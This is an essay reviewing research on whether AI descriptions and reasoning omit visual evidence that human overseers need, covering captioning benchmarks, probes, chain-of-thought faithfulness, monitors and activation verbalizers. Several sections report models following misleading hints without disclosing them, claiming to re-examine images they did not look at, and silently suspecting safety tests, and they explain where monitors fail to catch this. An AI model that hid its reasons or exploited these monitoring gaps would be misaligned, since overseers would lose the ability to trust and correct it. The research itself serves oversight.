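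To find cases in which the memory contained the answer, the researchers had GPT-6 Luna judge each stored history with careful reference captions in place of the pictures. It approved 245 cases in which the text held everything needed to answer the question. The researchers then replaced the pictures with captions of three to six sentences written by ordinary models, and the judge assessed the cases again. The memory was still sufficient in 165 of the 245 cases (67.3 per cent) with captions by Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 149 (60.8 per cent) with captions by GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Most of the other memories kept part of the necessary information, and in a few cases the judge returned no usable verdict.

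The lost details were small but specific:

- One question asked what appeared beside the mouse cursor on a Windows desktop. The answer was a loading spinner. GPT-4o-mini's caption listed the icons, the time and the date but no spinner, and Qwen3-VL-4B's caption turned it into a gear icon.
- Another asked what a player in the game Minecraft was holding while looking up into a tree. Both captions described the tree and the row of items at the bottom of the screen, but neither mentioned the green seeds in the player's hand.
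- A third showed a whiteboard on which somebody had planned when to resign. Crossed-out dates in one corner showed that the plan was still changing. GPT-4o-mini left the dates out. Qwen3-VL-4B copied them down but did not mention that someone had crossed them out.

The whiteboard is the most worrying example for an overseer because the second caption left out a state, which changed the meaning of the rest. A reader of that caption would learn of three dates and might take them for the current plan.

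Accuracy fell less than these results might suggest. A small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered 53.9 per cent of the questions correctly with the original images, 48.6 per cent with its own captions and 46.9 per cent with GPT-4o-mini's. Even with the images, it got nearly half the questions wrong, and in about 30 per cent of cases it got at least one simple factual question about the necessary evidence wrong. It had therefore often not been using the details that the captions left out, and a more capable model would have had more accuracy to lose.

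With the reference captions, the same model reached 75.6 per cent. Captions could therefore contain the information needed to answer, and this model used them better than it used the images. But Kim and colleagues had chosen the cases because the reference captions were sufficient, so the figure shows how much a caption can help when somebody already knows it is the right one. When they stored the model's own captions alongside the images, it scored 52.1 per cent, no better than with the images alone.

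### The details that go missing most often

CaptionQA's categories show what descriptions tend to leave out. The table gives averages across the tested models for the instruction "Describe this image in detail."

| Kind of content | Type of image | Average score | Questions the reader declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting, weather and time of day | Photographs | 82 | 15% |
| Actions and interactions | Photographs | 77 | 22% |
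| Attributes, including colour, count and state | Photographs | 69 | 33% |
| Position, distance and orientation | Photographs | 63 | 31% |
| Layout and structure | Documents | 65 | 24% |
| The activity or task in progress | Embodied scenes | 83 | 18% |
| Objects, their attributes and their relations | Embodied scenes | 65 | 37% |

Captions convey the kind of scene and what is happening in it far better than how things are arranged. On spatial questions about photographs, average scores were about 58 for relative position, 52 for orientation and 45 for distance. The models probably leave out spatial detail because they learned from human text, and people writing captions seldom mention that a cup is 30 centimetres from the edge of a table.

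A caption can omit an object's state even when one word would describe it. One of the benchmark's hardest questions is whether a scooter's umbrella-like canopy is open or closed. The canopy was open, but no model's caption led the reader to the right answer. Failing to mention the open guard at the press is the same kind of omission.

CaptionQA includes counts among the attributes and gives them no separate score in its summary. *CapProbe* found that newer models still have trouble with counts. Captions also handle small details poorly. On product pages, they preserved brand names (85) better than fine print (68). The loading spinner and the seeds were also small, but the model may have misperceived them. A model that calls a spinner a gear icon has detected an object but not recognized it.

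An *affordance* is an action that an object allows, such as gripping a handle or pressing a button within reach. Scores on affordance questions averaged about 55 in embodied scenes, well below the 78 for the broader group of questions about function. The caption "a mug on a counter" identifies the object but omits the direction of the handle, the distance to the edge and whether the mug is full. Captions are therefore weakest on much of the information that a machine needs to move safely and that a supervisor would need to judge the movement.

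Transcripts also leave out details of sound. If a worker answers a radio call about the press with "It's fine," the recording may contain a long pause, a strained voice and a grinding noise in the background, but an ordinary transcript keeps only the two words. Such transcripts usually omit pitch, loudness, speed, stress, hesitation, laughter and overlapping speech. Stress alone can change the meaning of a sentence. "I didn't open the guard" may deny the act or, with stress on "I", hint that somebody else did it. Conversation researchers use a notation, devised by Gail Jefferson, that marks overlaps, changes of pitch, and pauses to a tenth of a second. It keeps much more detail, but it takes training to write and is slow to read. Like a captioner, a transcriber who only adds notes such as "hesitates" has to judge which details matter.

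### Redrawing an image from its description

Another way to look for missing information is to have a model redraw an image from its description and compare the two pictures. Kodathala and Vunnam (2025) did this in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* with 150 prompts from a public collection. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash image model drew a picture from each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash described it, and the image model drew a second picture from the description.

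The researchers compared the pictures using three measures. LPIPS uses an image-recognition network to estimate how different two pictures would look to a person. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure at matching places, and gives identical images a score of 1. The third measure compares the average and spread of the colours. By the paper's thresholds, 99.3 per cent of the pairs differed substantially on LPIPS and 91.5 per cent on SSIM, but only 19.9 per cent on colour.

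An image generator usually produces different pictures from the same text, and Kodathala and Vunnam did not measure how different. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the description rather than the generator's randomness.

Even with a control, these measures would not show what an overseer has lost. One prompt asked for an innocent-eyed creature with pure white fur, drooping rabbit-like ears and cute little fangs. The description of the resulting picture mentions all of these, along with the forest, the mushrooms and the mist. A second picture can match that text and still put the creature and every tree somewhere else, which would change most of the pixels. Like the similarity ratings, the measures would also barely change if a redrawn frame of the press differed only in the guard. A better test would ask the same questions about both pictures and count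 how many answers changed.

### Longer captions, checklists and training

Asking for longer captions improves accuracy a great deal at first, then hardly at all. When CaptionQA prompted models for "a very short caption", they wrote 22 words on average. "Describe this image in detail" produced 356 words and raised accuracy by about 34 points. Asking for a "very long and detailed" caption produced 510 words but added only 0.4 points. The remaining losses must therefore come from details that the models fail to detect, or detect but leave out even when asked for a longer caption.

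GPT-5's average loss of 9.2 points therefore applies to descriptions of several hundred words. Another model can read those easily, but a person would need more than two minutes to listen to one at 160 words a minute. An alert on a phone or a line on the factory supervisor's screen is closer in length to the very short captions. Given those captions from GPT-5, the reader answered only 42 per cent of the photograph questions correctly, about 56 points below the result with the images. Most of that loss was open omission, with the reader declining 65 per cent of the questions it was allowed to decline.

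Giving models a checklist of what to describe often made their captions worse. The researchers gave the models the list of categories for each kind of image, such as "Attribute -> Color", and told them to skip whatever did not apply. Compared with asking for a very long caption, this lowered accuracy in 23 of the 25 main categories, by 10.8 points on average, even though the captions were longer. Models tended to write a few words under each heading. The effect varied widely by model and type of image. GPT-5's score fell from 90 to 72 on documents but rose from 83 to 85 on embodied scenes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score fell by less than a point. A short list of concrete questions about the press might work better than a general list of categories, but the factory would need to test it.

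A list can work well when it supplements a free description. Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Free Retrieval*, built an image search system that uses only text during a search. A vision-language model first describes each picture in detail, then separately lists every object with a short description, to catch what the first pass missed. A text model with about 300 million parameters compares these texts with the user's query. The system matched and often beat search systems that work from the images. Omissions matter less in search, though, because the text only has to distinguish one picture from the others in the collection, and the queries mostly mention things that people put into captions anyway.

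A stronger describer also helps, up to a point. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL caption a set of reasoning problems, then gave the captions to a text-only model. The text-only model's accuracy rose from 66.1 per cent with captions from the smallest describer to 75.1 per cent with the second largest, but only to 75.3 per cent with the largest. Tu and colleagues give no result for a model that had the images, so accuracy may have levelled off because the captions had become complete, or because the remaining errors came from the text-only model rather than the captions.

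Developers could train for caption utility directly, by rewarding a caption whenever a reader who sees only the caption answers correctly. Recent work comes close to this but mostly measures accuracy when the model can also see the image. Tu and colleagues train a model so that its answers from an image agree with its answers from a good caption of that image. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 6.0 points on mathematical problems and 2.4 on general ones. Vision-SR1, which adds a reward for perception to the usual reward for correct answers, scored 1.2 to 1.4 points above ordinary reinforcement learning in the tests in *Perception or Reasoning?* Both gains were measured with the image in view, so they don't show that the models' descriptions leave out less. A captioner trained on one set of questions may also learn to mention whatever those questions ask about and drop details that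 other questions need.

Some researchers avoid words and pass a model's internal vectors to the next model. *Latent-Lens* (Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris, 2026) connects a small vision-language model to a small text-only model in this way. The first model processes the image and the question, and a trained converter turns its internal state into three vectors, which the second model receives as if they were words. On CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn shapes, the second model scored 81.0 per cent with the vectors and 58.3 per cent with text. On GQA, which uses real photographs, it scored 65.4 per cent with the vectors and 61.8 per cent with text, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

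The comparison puts text at a disadvantage because the first model's messages averaged about one word. When Shahdloo and colleagues asked it for one or two sentences of relevant evidence, accuracy rose to 69.5 per cent on CLEVR but fell to 58.2 per cent on GQA. The vectors also had a converter trained for the task, while nobody trained the first model to write better messages. Even so, the CLEVR result suggests that a model's internal state can contain usable information about an image that its short answers omit. A person cannot read the three vectors, so a human supervisor would still need a report in words or access to the image.

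## Perceptions that shape an answer but go unreported

Shahdloo and colleagues passed vectors between models, and these vectors contained information about the image that the first model's short messages left out. That information may or may not matter to the answer.

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to read a fact from the model's internal vectors. If the model generates images as well as text, they can ask it for a drawing. Either test can show that the model holds the information. To learn whether it affects the answer, researchers have to change the image and see whether the answer changes.

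### Posters drawn from memory

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw the posters of nine well-known films and, separately, to describe the same posters in writing, giving it only the film's title each time. The poster of the second Harry Potter film shows Harry holding a sword, but the written description gave him a wand.

Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a list of requirements for each poster and graded both the description and the drawing three times, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The descriptions failed 45 per cent of the requirements and the drawings about 6 per cent. Roughly three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details, although the prompt had put accuracy ahead of completeness. The grading probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. When a first reading revealed an invented character, its absence became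 a requirement, and only the descriptions contained such inventions.

ChatGPT's internals are not public, so its drawings and descriptions could come from partly separate systems. Aerni and colleagues therefore trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. Training changed only the language model at the centre of each system, so anything learned about the faces had to be stored there. Given a name, the models drew portraits with accurate eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories. When the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about the same features, the models' accuracy was a third as high, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

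Both experiments test a model's memory of images, not its ability to describe an image in view. The open models were trained on names followed by portraits, never by descriptions. Aerni and colleagues compare the result with the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned a relationship in one direction struggles to state it in the other. The model at the factory has the frame in its input, so the 45 per cent figure can't be used to estimate the errors in its lines. As in the experiments, though, information in that model can be available to one kind of output and not to another. In a further test, a model that had learned from text alone to refuse requests for an unsafe kind of image still produced it when the request used an unrelated expression for the same thing.

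### Encoded but unused

When a model has the image in view, probes can show how far the visual information gets through it. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) gave open vision-language models six visual tasks, such as judging depth or finding the point in one picture that matches a marked point in another. They also read the answers from each model's vision encoder, without using the language model. The full models did much worse than their encoders, sometimes close to chance.

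When Fu and colleagues probed the visual vectors at every layer of the language model, they got about the same accuracy as from the encoder, so visual information fading across layers did not explain the loss. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. Retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the component that joins the two. For the task of outlining objects, however, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that visual information builds up over the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply.

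*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a model's ordinary error comes from failing to use what it has encoded. The researchers asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in some 6,000 photographs. Their probe uses the model's own output layer, which turns a vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. For a yellow car, they apply this layer to the vectors of the image patches that cover the car and check how highly "yellow" ranks. If it ranks above nine of ten other colours, the patch scores 0.9. A small classifier combines the scores from all the model's layers and is used to detect evidence for "yellow", and a second classifier is used to check that the patches identify a car.

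When LLaVA answered wrongly, the probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4 per cent of cases. For Qwen the figure was 70.0 per cent. A probe can be wrong too, so the paper derives a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence, and $n$ the share in which the probe finds none. Let $b$ be the share in which it finds none after the researchers have blurred or partly covered the object. Blurring may leave some evidence behind, so Veikherman and colleagues assume that the probe comes up empty at least as often when the evidence is truly missing. Then

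$$n \ge (1-\mu)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{n}{b}.$$

If, for example, the probe found no evidence in 20 per cent of errors and in 80 per cent of the blurred versions, at most a quarter of the errors could come from missing evidence, so the evidence must have been present in at least three quarters. The actual lower bounds are 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen. These bounds suggest that in most of the two models' mistakes about simple attributes, the model had the evidence but its answer did not reflect it.

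Researchers can get models to use some of this unused information. Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object's region, which corrected errors with evidence at twice the rate of errors without it. In *PatchGate*, Ko, Jung and colleagues (2026) worked with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model. Before it wrote a caption, they listed the objects they could read from its image patches, then made it more likely to use those words. Its captions covered 56.0 per cent of the visible objects, up from 49.4, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 7.5 to 6.6 per cent. However, the share of captions with at least one invented object rose slightly, from 31.4 to 34.3 per cent.

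A probe is trained separately from the model, so the information it can extract may differ from what the model can use. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) points out that a probe can exploit information that the model does not use successfully when generating text. A probe can also miss information that the model uses easily. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five attributes on which a vision-language model was right at least 93 per cent of the time, while no linear probe exceeded 67 per cent. Three of these attributes concerned small regions such as a person's hair or skin, and averaging the vectors over the whole person may have diluted the signal.

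None of these results shows a hidden influence. In a typical case from Veikherman and colleagues, the evidence was present, but the answer contradicted it.

### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether models' reasoning mentions the cues that change their answers. They took 100 questions about which of two boxed objects in a photograph was nearer the camera and made two versions of each, one with an irrelevant cue favouring the right answer and one with the cue favouring the wrong answer. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around an option. Others were in the picture, such as a hint written across it, a thicker box around one object, or a swap of the objects' left and right positions. If a model was right with the helpful version and wrong with the misleading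 one, they checked whether its reasoning named the cue as a factor.

Most models almost never mentioned the cues that shaped their answers. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, including Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini, did so much more often, but they mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object. The researchers saw only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so they may have missed some mentions.

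Balasubramanian and colleagues then tested cues that occur naturally. When models sorted photographs of birds into waterbirds and land birds, all of them reported at significant rates that they had relied on the background. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, none reported using gender, although many mentioned the person's gender in their reasoning. A supervisor who searched that reasoning for gender would have found it mentioned but not learned that it affected the answer. The researchers suspect that models report a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, but say they have no theory that explains the difference.

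In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested whether more acknowledgement of cues is a sign of progress, using drawings of coloured polygons. In one version, they added marks to the image indicating a wrong colour. In a second, they also added a text hint indicating the same colour. They kept only the scenes that a model had answered correctly without cues.

| Model | Scenes | Followed the image cue | Followed it and mentioned no cue | Followed when both cues were present | Followed and mentioned neither |
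|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 88% | 80% | 98% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 17% | 4% | 50% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 94% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 18 | 83% | 39% | 89% | 61% |

With the text hint added, three of the four models named a cue more often but also followed the wrong advice more often. A factory that tracked only how many of its model's errors came with no mention of a cue would have recorded an improvement. Qwen2.5-VL's explanations also mentioned the text far more often than the image marks. In the 49 errors it made with both cues present, it named only the text in 35, only the image marks in 3, both in 5 and neither in 6.

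Asking for disclosure did not fix the errors. When the prompt told Qwen2.5-VL to set out its visual evidence and acknowledge any cue, silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from 6 to none, but the model still followed the cues in 39 of the 40. On recoloured photographs, it followed them in 95 per cent of cases, up from 83. The samples are small, and the researchers chose their main comparison after seeing the data. They also cannot tell whether a model failed to report the marks or never recognized them as marks.

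### Ordinary objects instead of planted cues

Nobody plants misleading marks on most of the frames a supervisor deals with. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary photographs, from which an image editor removes one small object, such as a backpack. Eight open models answered a question about each picture before and after the removal. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a model gives to answer $k$ with the object present, and $p'_k$ the probability without it. The influence of the object is

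$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|.$$

If removing the tag from the press lowered "continue" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raised "stop" from 0.1 to 0.4, the shift would be 0.3. The researchers then measured how strongly the shift correlated with whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. A model that mentioned objects in proportion to their influence would have a high correlation.

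The correlations were weak. Reasoning that the model wrote before its answer had an average correlation of 0.200 on about 2,800 pairs of pictures with everyday questions, and 0.129 on about 2,500 pairs from a second collection. Explanations that it wrote after answering had higher averages, at 0.303 and 0.264. Even the highest average means that mentions account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in influence.

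A simpler score from the same tests looks much more reassuring, with averages between 0.895 and 0.951. It counts a failure only when removing an object changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention that object. Removal seldom changed the answer. On 500 of the pictures, Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer 13.8 per cent of the time when it reasoned first, so explanations that never mentioned a removed object would still have scored 0.862.

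The difference between reasoning before the answer and explaining afterwards is less certain than it appears from the correlations. With reasoning first, the average shift was 0.138 when the editor removed the object from those 500 pictures, and still 0.079 when it reproduced them without removing anything. With explaining afterwards, the average shift was 0.096 with the removal and 0.035 without it. More than half of the shift with reasoning first therefore appears without any removal, presumably because a slightly different picture can lead to a different chain of reasoning. This noise lowers a correlation whether or not the explanations are honest.

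### What a second model can detect

An overseer could give the written reasoning to a *monitor*, a second model that checks it for signs of trouble. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested how much a monitor can recover. They used geometry problems in which the diagram contained the whole problem, including the question, and added a line of text endorsing a wrong answer, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." Because the hint was the only text with any content, a model that followed it was relying on text over image. They tested only problems that the model usually solved without the hint.

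The monitor read the reasoning in one of two conditions. In the first, it was told that there might have been a hint and had to judge whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the second, it was not told about a hint and had to judge whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image. The second task is closer to real supervision, where nobody knows in advance which cue to look for.

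For Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which reasons at length, the monitor did better when it was told about the hint. In one response, the model correctly calculated a length as $2\sqrt{3}$, checked the result, and then gave the professor's answer because the professor had said so. A monitor looking for a hint would easily detect this. But when it had to judge whether the model relied on the image or the text, the monitor often mistook long, fluent reasoning for careful study of the diagram.

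The older Qwen2.5-VL showed the opposite pattern. It seldom mentioned the hint, but its short reasoning had visible gaps. On one problem, it calculated an angle of 55 degrees, stated that this was not among the options, and chose the hinted 90 degrees without explanation. The monitor given the hint question reported that the model had ignored the hint, while the monitor given the image-or-text question flagged that the answer did not follow from the diagram. GPT-5.4-mini, a different monitor, scored about the same on the image-or-text task in the two cases where the researchers tried it.

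Moving the hint into the image made little difference to most results. The exception was a subtle line of fake debugging output, which rarely affected the models as text but had a measurable effect in the image.

### Recognition comes before the words

Some of a model's reasoning is likely to appear in its text because each word it writes passes through a fixed number of layers, 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input for the next words. A long calculation therefore tends to leave written steps that a person can read.

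A model needs no such written trail to recognize an object. In the models that Veikherman and colleagues studied, as in most current ones, the visual tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on those before it. The vectors for the guard's patches are therefore complete before the model has processed the question or written anything. The model can also use simple knowledge about what it recognizes without writing it down. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues describe answering a factual question about a picture as two internal steps, forming a representation of the thing shown and then recalling facts about it. If "TESTED OK" makes the model more likely to recommend "continue", that association can act within a single pass through the layers.

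The visual tokens $v$ also remain available when the model gives its answer $a$. After the reasoning $w$, the probability of the answer is $P(a \mid v, q, w)$, so a perception can influence the answer directly and bypass the text. For the text to account for everything the picture contributed at that point, the picture would have to add nothing once the text is known:

$$I(A;V \mid Q,W) = 0.$$

Even that would not be enough for the supervisor, because a cue can also act earlier, by changing what the model writes. In one of Rahimiakbar's scenes, Qwen2.5-VL correctly reported that an eight-sided polygon was purple. With misleading marks in the image, it wrote that the polygon was red and chose red. The answer followed from the text, but the text did not show why the model had written "red", and checking the later steps would not reveal the reason.

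Models often settle on an answer before they start reasoning. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues stopped models at several points in their reasoning and asked for an answer each time. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct was right, it had typically settled on its answer before writing any reasoning. The Thinking version typically took six steps to settle on a right answer but only one to settle on a wrong one, so much of the text it writes after an early mistake justifies that mistake.

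### When the model reasons through its description

The six steps matter because they suggest that some of the text helps the model reach its answer. On 436 geometry problems where the diagram contained all the information, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered 108 correctly without reasoning, almost exactly what guessing among four options would give. With reasoning, it answered 254 correctly, correcting 162 wrong answers and changing 16 right ones to wrong. The reasoning text therefore helped produce the answers and was not just a report written after the fact.

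The evidence from Zhang's mirrored photographs was even stronger for open models, whose answers followed what they had written almost regardless of the picture. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, found the same dependence in DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. Inserting mistakes into the written steps changed accuracy considerably, while replacing the zoomed-in crops with ones from the wrong part of the image hardly changed it.

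Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the crops. The swap alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers kept the written steps fixed. If a model had already written down what the crop showed, changing the crop afterwards would have little effect. Their second test gives stronger evidence, because GPT-4o often judged the original crops insufficient to answer the question or unrelated to the model's answer. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites another study in which models wrote that they were re-examining an image but didn't do so. If a model writes "let me look at the guard again", the supervisor needs other evidence that it looked.

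A monitor can check the arithmetic in a chain of thought, and the answer may depend on that arithmetic. But the monitor can't tell from the wording where the observations used in the arithmetic came from. The model might write "angle 1 is 50 degrees" because it read the diagram, because a hint made that value convenient, or because such problems often use 50.

### Turning activations into sentences

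If the text leaves something out, one option is to translate the model's internal vectors, or *activations*, into text as well. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the first and explains it in English. The third, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the verbalizer and reconstructor when the recreated activation is close to the original, so no one has to know beforehand what the activation means.

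Anthropic used the method on Claude models during safety tests. One test checked whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16 per cent of cases, the explanations showed signs that the model suspected a test, although it never wrote this. The rate was 26 per cent on a popular set of programming problems and below 1 per cent on real conversations. In another experiment, an investigator had to find a motive that researchers had trained into a model. The investigator succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the explanations, compared with less than 3 per cent using other tools.

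These explanations therefore seem to reveal some information that the model represents internally but does not write. But Anthropic warns that they can be wrong. In its example, an explanation quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. False claims about the model's thinking are much harder to check than invented quotations, which a reader can compare with the text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and seeks confirmation by other methods.

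The more basic objection is that a good reconstruction doesn't require a good explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system whose explanations identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. At the press, "the frame with the worker in a yellow helmet" might identify an activation without revealing whether the guard was open.

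The verbalizer may also be describing the input rather than the model's interpretation of it. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Anthropic's verbalizer is first trained on Claude's summaries of the preceding text. The monitorability paper cites a finding that publicly released versions largely summarize, with many made-up quotations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence against this. Its test models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and verbalized the difference, which recovered the word for most of the test models. The hints may have helped, but a summary of the conversation would not have contained the word.

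Most of this work concerns models that process text. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* applies the idea to visual representations, and one of its failures shows how much the result depends on wording. When the researchers asked about the "state" of an object, meaning a condition such as open or broken, the vision-language model itself gave answers such as "none" or "California", and its accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent. The tool interprets the vectors using the model's understanding of the question, so it misread the question in the same way and sometimes named American states too. Asking which word best described the object's state eliminated those answers.

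Explanations of activations are not limited to what the model under study mentions. They are still limited by language, since some shades and wobbles have no name, and the verbalizer that writes them can also leave things out. They are also long. Anthropic's version writes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation. Gemma 3 turns an image into 256 visual tokens, so at 200 tokens per explanation, explaining one layer's activations for a single frame would take more than 51,000 tokens. No supervisor could read that much for every frame, and a summary would again leave things out.

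When the factory knows a question in advance, a probe can answer it without relying on the model's written sentence. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probes with a text model's own answers when sorting queries by the abilities they required. The probes alone got all three labels right in 29.6 per cent of queries, and the written answers alone in 3.6 per cent. A probe for the guard could run on every frame and trigger an alarm even if the model's written line didn't mention the guard. But probing would not reveal that a tag was changing the recommendation unless somebody had already thought of the tag.

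## Does oversight through language hide the evidence that matters most?

For anything that nobody has thought to probe for, the factory supervisor depends on what the model writes. That dependence is the starting point for an argument against overseeing AI systems through language. It has four premises:

1. The overseer decides from the report alone.
2. The report loses some of the evidence.
3. What it loses is disproportionately what matters to the decision.
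4. The overseer cannot tell from the report that anything is missing.

If all four hold, a supervisor could read a year of accurate lines and approve every one without ever seeing the facts that should have led someone to stop the press.

People can draw conclusions of very different strength from this. One is that reports lose something. Another is that they lose more of what is important than of what is trivial. The strongest is that they lose exactly the fact that would have changed the decision. To separate these, let $w_i$ be the cost of not knowing fact $i$ about a frame, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the report omits that fact and 0 if it doesn't. Over $n$ facts, the average cost of the omissions is

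$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i m_i = \bar{w}\,\bar{m} + \mathrm{Cov}(w, m).$$

If omissions are unrelated to importance, the expected loss is the average omission rate times the average importance. The covariance between omission and importance is positive when important facts are omitted more often than unimportant ones.

Suppose a frame shows ten facts and the report omits three. Omitting the fact that the guard is open does 100 units of harm, and omitting any other fact does 1. Three random omissions would do about 33 units of harm on average. Omitting three trivial facts does 3, while omitting the open guard and two trivial facts does 102. A test that only counts omissions gives the same score, three out of ten, in every case.

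Researchers have established that verbal reports lose some perceptual evidence. Some evidence suggests that they lose more of what matters than of the rest, mainly when an anomaly is faint. Reports would lose exactly the decisive fact only if the AI system's omissions followed the overseer's beliefs. Of the proposed reasons for the loss, only training on approval would produce such a system.

### Asking questions as well as reading

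Some people have only the report. A blind person who photographs a medicine bottle and listens to a description cannot check the description by looking. The factory supervisor could open the frame to check, but usually doesn't.

An obvious objection is that the overseer can ask questions. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind or low-vision people a phone app that described a photograph in one sentence and then answered questions about it. Over two weeks, the participants used the app 551 times and asked questions on 375 of those occasions, often about medicines, food or labels.

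The app's descriptions were more reliable than its answers to questions. About 8 per cent of the descriptions contained something false, whereas 22.2 per cent of the replies to the 549 questions that the photographs could answer were at least partly false. For questions about text, 34.6 per cent of the replies were at least partly false, with errors such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. One man asked whether there was any blue mould on his cheese. The app replied that none was visible, but a friend standing nearby saw the mould.

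The app ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the rates are out of date. But the objection would be limited even with better models, because an answer is one more report from the same describer and the overseer still decides from text. Asking questions also helps only with what the overseer thinks to ask about. The premise therefore holds for some uses of AI and fails for others, and an organization can make it false by having people look at the evidence itself.

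### Evidence the overseer would have missed anyway

Tests of caption utility show that reports lose evidence. Even with GPT-5's captions of several hundred words, a reader was about nine percentage points less accurate than with the images. Whether that loss harms anyone depends on what the overseer would have done with the image.

Even experts can miss evidence in front of them when they are searching for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times as large as the average nodule, and about 83 per cent of the radiologists failed to notice it.

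Human descriptions are incomplete too. A systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, includes a study in which readers assessed chest X-ray reports by an AI system and by radiologists. The readers gave 8,580 ratings to each group of reports, and judged that a finding was missing in 18.5 per cent of the ratings for the AI reports and 17.8 per cent for the radiologists' reports. Many of these ratings concern the same X-rays, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of ratings suggests. Still, replacing a radiologist's report with the system's would have lost little in that study.

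Reports do lose evidence, but the harm should be judged by what the particular overseer would have noticed in the original. A supervisor loses useful evidence when a report leaves out an open machine guard, which anyone could see, but may lose nothing if the missing detail is a pattern in a thermal image that they would not have spotted.

### Whether anomalies drop out

The first reason to expect descriptions to omit important evidence is that describers favour what is typical. A model that writes the likeliest statement combines the evidence in the image with how common each possibility is. Suppose the guard on a press is open in 2 per cent of frames, so the odds before looking are 1 to 49. The image is dim, and the visible details are 20 times as likely with an open guard as with a closed one. The odds are now 20 to 49, a 29 per cent chance that the guard is open. The model still writes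 "guard closed" because that is likelier, even though stopping the press would be worthwhile at any chance of an open guard above 1 per cent.

On this account, only faint anomalies disappear. A wide-open guard in good light would easily overcome odds of 1 to 49. Data from live medical use fit this pattern. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the drafts of a system that wrote X-ray reports across 12 hospitals could pick out unexpected cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that needed urgent attention. Among 97,651 X-rays there were 33 such cases, and the system flagged 24. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain". The drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax.

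However, small signs are hard to see whether or not they are unusual. To show that rarity caused the difference, researchers would have to compare rare findings with common ones that are equally hard to see, and Huang and colleagues did not set out to do this.

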